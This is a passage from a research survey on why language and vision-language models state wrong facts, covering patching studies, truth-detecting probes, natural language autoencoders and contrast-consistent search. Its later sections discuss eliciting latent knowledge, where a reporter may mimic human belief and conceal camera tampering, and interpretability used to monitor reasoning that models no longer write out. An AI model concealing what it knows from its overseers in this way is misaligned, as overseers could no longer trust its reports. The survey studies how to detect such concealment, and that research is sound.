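Venhoff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by supplying what the early layers would have added. For each of three LLaVA models, they chose 100 questions that the text-only language model answered correctly from the name but the VLM answered wrongly from the picture. They then took the outputs that the networks in the early layers produced for the name and copied them into the VLM's run on the picture. This fixed 35 percent of the errors on average, compared with 16 percent when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

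The result supports their account, but less than it first seems to. They chose the position that most favoured the text-only model's answer, which was correct for all 100 questions, so the comparison with random positions was unfair. The copied outputs may also contain the fact itself, and giving a model the answer would help regardless of what had caused the error.

Another patching test, which used nothing from the text-only model, copied the visual tokens' later hidden states back into earlier layers of the VLM so that they could pass through those layers a second time. This should help a lot if the only problem is that recognition happens too late, but it fixed only 13 percent of the errors. For two of the three models, however, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, where recognition may not have been complete.

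A simpler way to give a model a second pass is to have it write the subject's name. Once "Perito Moreno Glacier" is in the text, the early layers can process it like any other name. Venhoff and colleagues told the VLMs to describe the image, identify the subject, summarise what they knew about it and then answer. When the question included the name, the researchers gave a similar instruction without the image steps.

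| Model | Name, direct answer (%) | Picture, direct answer (%) | Name, with reasoning (%) | Picture, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Most models gained more on pictures than on names, and Pixtral-12B's gap between the two disappeared. The instruction works well in practice for the more capable models, but these results are weak evidence for late recognition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognises subjects early and had almost no gap to close, yet it gained 15 points, while LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises them late and lost a point. The instruction also asks for background knowledge, so the gains can't all be attributed to naming the subject.

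### Sorting errors with a tree of questions

The studies so far removed recognition failures to examine recall. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) kept these failures and tried to classify every outcome. They tested four VLMs (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and removed any question that at least one of them could answer from a blank white image. This left 4,863 picture questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about plants and animals from iNaturalist.

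Their method asks up to four questions about each case, arranged as a tree:

1. **Does the model recognise the subject?** It has to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same general kind.
2. **If not, did poor image quality cause the failure?** If so, the case is a "visual-evidence failure". Otherwise it is an "unknown entity".
3. **If the model recognises the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?** If so, the case is a "success".
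4. **If the answer is wrong, does naming the subject fix it?** If so, the fact is "unrecallable". Otherwise it is "unknown".

One picture shows Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China. Asked which country the complex is in, a VLM answered "In Beijing". It then said the picture did not show Mukden Palace but the Forbidden City. The tree stops there and labels the case "unknown entity".

Another picture shows a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. A VLM placed its native range on the east coast of North America but agreed that it was a pale tussock moth. The next question in the tree is therefore where the pale tussock moth is native to. The fact would be classed as "unrecallable" if the VLM answered correctly and "unknown" if it was wrong again.

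The table gives the range across the four models for each outcome, leaving out the visual-evidence failures, which the researchers created artificially.

| Outcome | iNaturalist (%) | PopVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Success | at most 20.8 (Llama) | at most 34.9 (Gemma) |

Unknown facts usually accounted for the largest group of failures. When a model passed the recognition check but answered wrongly, naming the subject fixed at most about 30 percent of the errors on iNaturalist and 36 percent on PopVQA.

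### Predicting the branches from hidden states

Vo and colleagues then trained a probe for each decision on hidden states from before the model began its answer. They graded the probes by PR-AUC, which measures how well a probe finds the positive cases without false alarms. Its chance level is the share of positive cases, so it differs between decisions. The scores below are averages over the four models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

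| Decision | Hidden states used by the best probe | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | Last visual token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or degraded image | Last visual token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97 is much less impressive than it looks. The two datasets contain mostly clear photographs, so the researchers took pictures that a model had recognised and degraded them in four steps with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, keeping the first version that the model failed to recognise. Every visual-evidence failure is a damaged image and every unknown entity is an original, so a probe can separate them by detecting the damage, without any information about why recognition failed. Vo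 and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs fail in other ways, such as bad framing or an object that hides part of the subject. The damaged images also count as recognition failures in the first decision, so detecting blur would raise that score too.

The last decision matters most for telling missing knowledge from failed recall. Vo and colleagues call its signal weak, but it may be stronger than they think. By their own counts, naming the subject fixes roughly a quarter to a third of the errors at this point in the tree. If those are the positive cases, chance would be near 30, not the 50 they report. They also give a chance level of 31 for the decision about degraded images, although they describe its two classes as equal in size. The two chance levels may have been swapped, or the researchers may have balanced the classes differently for the test. The score of 53.5 would be a useful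 signal if chance is 30, but almost no signal if it is 50.

Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a matching repair for each error, and accuracy rose.

### Cases in the wrong branch

The recognition check relies on the model's answer, so a VLM whose hidden states encode Mukden Palace, but which answers "no" when asked about it, gets the label "unknown entity". This would be a reporting failure at the first step, and the tree has no branch for it. Vo and colleagues accept that the label does not show that the entity is absent from the model's hidden states. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) gives some reason to expect such failures. It found that the vision encoder and the connector preserve most of the information needed for tasks such as telling similar things apart, and that performance drops at the model's final response.

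The check is also strict, because a model has to get all four names right. If a model recognised every subject but answered 5 percent of the yes-or-no questions wrongly, with independent errors, it would still fail 19 percent of the time. That is about as large as many of the reported shares of unknown entities.

On the other hand, the three wrong names may be easy to reject. For the moth, they could be any other insects, so a model that can tell a moth from a beetle might pass without knowing the species. North America has its own tussock moths, and a model that mistook the picture for one of them could well have given the same wrong answer. The tree would then record a recognition problem as a problem with facts.

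Oddly, the tree also checks recognition before correctness. If the VLM had mistaken Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and answered "China", it would have been right, but the case would still count as an unknown entity. The shares in that row are therefore not strictly shares of errors.

"Unknown fact" is also too strong a name. It means only that the model failed the original question and one version that included the name. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail a direct question about a fact but can supply the fact when given the surrounding article. The model probably stores some of the "unknown" facts, and repeating the same questions with the surrounding articles would show how many.

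The share of unrecallable facts may be too high for a different reason. The tree counts wrong answers that become right when the question names the subject, but not right answers that become wrong. Venhoff and colleagues found no net gap for Gemma-3-12B and a gap of 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Vo and colleagues also tested both models, and at least 13 percent of each model's cases ended up as unrecallable. The two studies used different questions, but part of the contrast could come from answers that change in both directions when the wording changes. Rewording the question without adding the name would show how many answers change anyway.

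*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where models fail. It examined VLMs that think before answering. Another AI model read each wrong response and its reasoning, then judged whether the VLM had misidentified the subject. Most errors began with a misidentification, and the models answered most of these questions correctly once they had the right name. Thinking may explain much of the difference between the findings. A model that writes down a name before answering has already done what Venhoff and colleagues recommend, so recall causes fewer errors and wrong names account for a larger share of those that remain. The yes-or-no check used by Vo and colleagues may also pass many subjects that a model could not have named unaided.

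## Classifiers trained to recognise true answers from internal states

Questioning a model can reveal only the facts that some wording elicits. A probe might find more, because it reads the hidden states directly. Much of the research on factual errors uses probes that predict whether a statement or an answer is true, but researchers disagree about what these probes detect.

### How a linear probe learns

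A researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and the same sentence with "Boston". The model reads each one, and the researcher saves its hidden state h at one chosen layer and token. The label y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The probe turns h into a probability p that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

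Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the total up or down. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a large positive total gives a p near 1.

Training starts with all weights at zero. At each step it adds (y − p)h to w and (y − p) to b for every statement, usually scaled down to keep the steps small. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, (2, 1) for the true statement and (0, 1) for the false one. The first step adds 0.5 × (2, 1) and subtracts 0.5 × (0, 1), which makes w = (1, 0).

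| Step | w | b | p for the true statement | p for the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1.24, −0.38) | −0.38 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

After two training steps, the probe's scores for the statements are on opposite sides of 0.5. The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of training. If one of these has the hidden state (1.5, 0), the probe gives it a score of 0.81, which is correct if the statement is true.

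Testing a probe on new statements is essential. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can separate almost any 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Testing on new statements doesn't rule out every shortcut. If "Paris" is the right answer to many training questions, the probe may learn to favour "Paris" and do well on new questions too. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for probes of grammar, in which each word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. A version for facts would give each answer a random label, say 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon", and test the probe on new questions with the same answers. A probe that scores 90 percent on truth and 85 percent on the random labels may be doing little more than memorising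 names. One that scores 90 and 52 has probably found a property represented in the hidden states, but that property could be something other than truth, such as how familiar the subject is.

### From typed statements to the model's own answers

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) was an early attempt. It trained a small neural network, instead of a linear probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's hidden states. The classifier labelled 71 to 83 percent of sentences correctly on average, depending on the model. The title overstates the result, since a model that reads a false sentence written by someone else is not lying. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this design, among others, failed on sentences with "not".

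Orgad and colleagues had four models answer questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes to predict which answers were correct. The probes usually worked best on layers in the middle or later part of the network. There is a signal at the tokens that spell out the answer, and also a strong one before the reply begins. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia, a probe on the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for one on the last token of the finished reply. Since the model has not yet written an answer at the end of the question, the probe may be detecting how familiar the question is, or an answer that is already taking shape.

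Training a probe on hidden states sometimes adds little to what the model's output scores already provide. On trivia questions with Llama-3-8b-instruct, the probe reached 0.83, while taking the lowest score among the answer's tokens, which needs no training, reached 0.79. The gap was much larger for Mistral-7b-instruct on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. There the probe reached 0.92 and the lowest token score 0.53.

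Orgad and colleagues also used the probes to choose between answers. The model answered each question 30 times, and they kept the answer that the probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. It barely changed on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but it rose by as much as 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones. These groupings slightly exaggerate the probe's advantage over picking the most common answer. In the first group, that method fails by definition because one wrong answer makes up at least half of the 30. Still, the gains suggest that hidden states can indicate that an answer is correct even when the model seldom gives it.

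A detector of truth in general should work on any subject, and these probes mostly did not. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was usually above 0.5 but rarely better than the output scores alone. Even that was generous, because they counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, so that 0.3 became 0.7. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. (The debate over whether probes share one truth direction is a separate matter.)

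They then trained probes to predict how a model would behave over the 30 attempts. The probes were much worse at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67) than those on which it gave many different answers (0.84 to 0.90).

### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

A probe may flag "Boston" as wrong without the hidden states encoding "Hartford". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to get around this by comparing many possible answers to the same question. They score the model's knowledge of a fact as

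K = pairs in which the correct answer outranks the wrong one / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

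One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives three scores for each of Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, the second is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the third comes from a linear probe.

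| Candidate | Correct? | Writes it | Replies "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers first, so K is 1. But it scores every candidate below 0.5, so as an ordinary true-or-false classifier it would have rejected all six. "Volvo" also scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group", so K can be 1 even when the probe only weakly prefers a correct answer.

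Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the reference answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, and made sure that these did not reveal the test facts. For training, they paired each of the model's correct answers with a wrong answer to the same question, which they drew by sampling more randomly.

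The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. The best external score came from asking the models whether an answer was true, and for Llama it came close to the probe's. Llama could often recognise the answer when shown it, so much of its apparent difficulty was in producing the answer.

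On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is the study's most striking evidence that a model can encode a fact it almost never states. However, the probe may have ranked some reference answers first only because they were names of real people. When a question asks for an obscure person's spouse, the reference answer is a real person, but many of the sampled names may belong to nobody. Adding the correct spouses of other people to the list would show whether the probe also ranks those first.

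The comparison between scores is also somewhat uneven because the probe, unlike the external scores, was trained on thousands of labelled answers to the same kinds of question. Under the definition, the probe must beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three (the third adjusts the probability of writing the answer for the answer's length). A better way of asking the model could narrow the gap between the probe and the external scores.

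Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the samples had always included the reference answer, so the larger obstacle is getting the model to produce the right answer at all.

### Ignorance, and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured how often a model gets a fact wrong that it can readily state, a question that hidden knowledge leaves open. They first asked each question six times after three worked examples. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the case as ignorance, which corresponds to a knowledge failure. If it was right all six times, they counted the fact as known and tried to induce an error by changing the prompt. They excluded questions that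 the model answered correctly only some of the time.

The experiment used four kinds of prompt. The mildest was a request for factual and precise answers, and the second was a similar request in the voice of an invented person. The third had typing errors and a story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The harshest put three wrong answers before the question. The models failed on 4 to 24 percent of the facts they had just shown they knew. Even the mildest prompt could cause errors. Mistral-7B-v0.3 knew that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" after being told to be factual.

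Some of these failures may come from the format. The mildest prompt had one worked example instead of three, and Simhi and colleagues looked for the expected words only in the first five tokens, so a correct answer could count as wrong if those words came later.

They then added a sentence telling the model to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors from ignorance. The difference suggests that the two kinds of error need different repairs, but some of it comes from how the errors were selected. The model had already answered the first group correctly under another prompt, so almost any new wording might restore some of those answers. Adding a neutral sentence instead would show how many. The low figure for the second group would be expected if the model lacked the facts, since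 an instruction cannot supply them.

Linear probes could distinguish between correct answers, errors from ignorance, and errors on known facts better than chance. A probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt also predicted errors under another, which suggests that the artificial prompts have something in common. Training on the model's own errors helped, because different models failed on different questions. A probe trained on one model's errors may miss many of another's.

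### Does the probe detect truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and a model may use that link to say, wrongly, that he was born there. Inside the model, recalling this false association would look like recalling a fact. The paper's example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false and illustrates how an association can mislead. He worked and taught there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

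To test the idea, they gave 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata facts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. When an answer was wrong, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because it depended heavily on the subject, and they called all other errors "unassociated". For example, if a model has no information about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error would be unassociated.

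| Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of existing detectors | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

For the last row, Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions where it made one kind of error, while still giving its correct answers. The model could not distinguish associated errors from correct answers well enough to learn this reliably.

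The sorting rule accounts for some of the difference. It selects the errors whose dependence on the subject most resembles that of correct answers, so a detector that responds to this dependence is bound to be worse at separating the two. Cheang and colleagues accept that the similar attention patterns follow from the rule, but they found further similarities when they disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token. The hidden states at the subject's name were also about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors.

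A detector of recall could look like a good detector of truth, because most errors (84 percent of Llama-3-8B's here) are unassociated. Combining the two AUROC ranges in that proportion gives roughly 0.80 to 0.89, even though the detectors are often close to guessing on associated errors. Orgad and colleagues' best trivia probes scored 0.83 and 0.85. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a high overall score isn't enough to establish whether a probe detects truth or recall.

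The balance between the two kinds of error also changes with the subject's popularity. For the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 1 percent of answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, the figures were 14 and 34 percent, so nearly three in ten errors were associated errors, the kind that detectors miss. Users probably ask more about well-known subjects, so a detector may work less well for users than its test score suggests.

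If the classifiers detect recall, that would explain several of Orgad and colleagues' results. The signal at the end of the question could show that the model recognises the subject. The classifiers would do poorly on repeated wrong answers because a strong false association would produce the same error every time. Their transfer between tasks would be limited because recalling facts matters for trivia but much less for arithmetic or for judging a film review.

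The recall view does not explain the ranking of answers in *Inside-Out* as easily. All the candidates answer the same question, so familiarity with the question's subject cannot explain why one ranks above another. "B58" has links to both BMW and Volvo, yet the probe favours Volvo. A defender of this view could reply that the model associates the B58 bus with Volvo more strongly than with BMW, and that for most facts the strongest association is also the true answer.

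To test the two views on the Obama example, a researcher could have the probe rank Honolulu and Chicago as answers to two questions, where Obama was born and where he taught law. A probe for truth should rank Honolulu first for the birthplace question and Chicago first for the teaching question, while one that measures the strength of association should rank Chicago first for both. Repeating this for thousands of subjects would be more informative than another AUROC on mixed errors. For now, the recall view seems to better explain probes that judge one answer at a time, while hidden knowledge remains plausible for probes that compare answers.

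Simhi and colleagues' results fit either view. A prompt that makes a model name the wrong ocean may stop it from retrieving the right one, or the model may retrieve the right one and fail to use it. Their probes show that hidden states differ between correct answers and errors on known facts, but not whether the model retrieved the right answer when it made an error.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

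Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that the probe's signal has at least two sources, although both views treat it as having one. They trained probes on 12 models and four sets of questions, then blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's classification of the answer changed in some cases and hardly changed in others.

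Two tests confirmed the split. One swapped in the key words from another question, which made a correct answer wrong, and this changed the probe's verdict much more often in the first group. The other removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, and the verdicts in the second group stayed about the same. An answer alone can carry the signal the probe reads if it says more than the question asked for. For example, a reply that names Columbia and adds that the South Carolina State House is there contains claims that the model can process without the question.

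Answers whose verdict changed when the question was blocked were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal depends on the link between question and answer when the model knows the fact, and on the answer alone when it does not. This fits the idea that probes partly detect recall. But blocking the question may just make the probe call most answers wrong. The changed verdicts would then mostly have started as "correct", and those answers would be right more often anyway. Comparing answers whose verdicts did and did not change, among those with the same original verdict, would remove this problem.

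Luo and colleagues used this distinction to improve error detection. They trained separate probes for the two kinds of case and combined them, and also tried strengthening the relevant signals in the hidden states. These methods improved AUROC by up to 10 percent.

### Translating internal activity into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Finding out what else the hidden states contain requires a more open-ended tool, and AI developers now have a pressing reason to want one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic has moved its interpretability team towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey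 writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

A natural language autoencoder translates this activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what a hidden state contains, so a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training rewards the first model for such descriptions and corrects the second model's reconstructions.

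Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

Their tool scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect tool scores 1. A tool can score well even if its text makes no sense to people, so they first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the model that writes the text for drifting too far.

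The descriptions helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

They also changed a description to see whether the model's output would change to match. Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt the hidden state from both versions and added the difference to the model's own state. When the added difference was large enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The success rate is modest, but it is evidence that the model uses the information described, which a probe's accuracy alone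 cannot show.

A simpler approach produces single words instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such readout, the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts at the middle layers. In their early tests, it found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than two previous versions did.

Text descriptions of hidden states are meant to help detect hallucinations, but the model that writes them also hallucinates. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Detecting factual errors, however, depends on the details. If a model answers "Boston" and the description of its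 hidden state mentions "Hartford", the describing model may have supplied "Hartford" from its own weights, since it began as a copy of the same model. A researcher would need to check with another method, such as changing "Hartford" in the description and seeing whether the model's answers change with it.

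## Contrast-consistent search

Probes trained with labels learn from people's judgements about what is true. This does little harm for easily checked facts, such as the capital of Connecticut. But if people share a misconception or can't check the answer, the probe may learn to predict what people believe instead of what the model knows. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to avoid this by looking, without labels, for a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones.

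### Two reporters with the same training record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with labels using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. In one sequence, a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. The model must encode the tampering in some form, or it could not predict what the camera would show. The owners therefore train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

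They train the reporter on simple cases that people can label with confidence. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these right. A "direct translator" takes the answer from the model's own representation of the vault and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people. If it hides a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

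Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine hidden states.

### How the search works

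Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from a fact about truth that needs no labels: "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. Their method has six steps:

1. **Build contrast pairs.** Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form one pair. For film reviews, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative".
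2. **Save the hidden states.** Run the model on both texts and keep the hidden state of the last token of each.
3. **Normalise.** Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state.
4. **Map each state to a probability.** Use a linear probe of the same form as a labelled one. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
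5. **Train the probe.** Adjust its weights to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

   consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

   confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

6. **Give a verdict.** Compute ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] and answer "Yes" if it is above 0.5.

Without the third step, the probe could reach a loss of zero by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every text that ends in "No".

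Suppose the probe gives the cat question p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The verdict is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The table compares this pair with others.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
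| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but cannot tell true texts from false ones. The confidence loss penalizes it by adding 0.25, which makes its total loss five times that of the 0.9 and 0.2 pair. The confidence loss alone would not be enough, since a probe could reduce it to zero by giving both texts a probability of 0.

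The last two rows show that the losses don't determine which side is true. A probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong have the same total loss. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher test accuracy, so their evaluation used labels and no probe could score below 50 percent. They also describe how one could, in principle, choose the reading without labels by using statements joined with "and".

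### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, sorting articles by topic, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. Most of these test whether a model can classify a text it is given, not whether it has stored a fact.

| Model | Model's own answers (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
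|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| **Mean without T0** | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 points on average, but by less than 2 points without T5. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. The labelled probe beat CCS by more than 12 points, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information that CCS did not find.

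The most relevant result for reporting failures came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were robust to these prompts, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS could evidently still recover the right answers from the model's hidden states when the model stopped giving them.

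It is less clear why the model stopped. Burns and colleagues found that prompts beginning with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitating the errors. The result also depended on which part of the model they tested. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer. The high scores came from CCS on the encoder. On the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

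### Other features that pass the same test

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, h could be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's verdict is ½[h + h] = h, so it achieves a perfect loss by sorting questions only by whether their number of letters is even or odd.

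In another theorem, they start from any probe at all and any way of sorting the questions, and show that a probe with exactly the same loss sorts them that way. (This proof uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss.)

Neither theorem shows that CCS would find such a probe in practice. A linear probe can use only what the hidden states encode along one direction, and a model is unlikely to encode letter counts this way. But the theorems do show that the losses alone give no reason to expect CCS to find truth. If it does, that is because truth happens to be prominent in the hidden states.

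Farquhar and colleagues then made other features stand out. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A plain detector of "Banana" would give them equal outputs and fail the consistency test. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may represent combinations of features, such as the inserted word together with the answer. Suppose the answers "positive" and "negative" are further apart along some direction when the prompt ends in "Banana":

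| Prompt ends in | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | "Positive" after normalising | "Negative" after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is 1 for the "positive" texts and −1 for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages leaves the two texts in each pair with opposite signs, as CCS requires. The inserted word determines which one is positive, regardless of the review.

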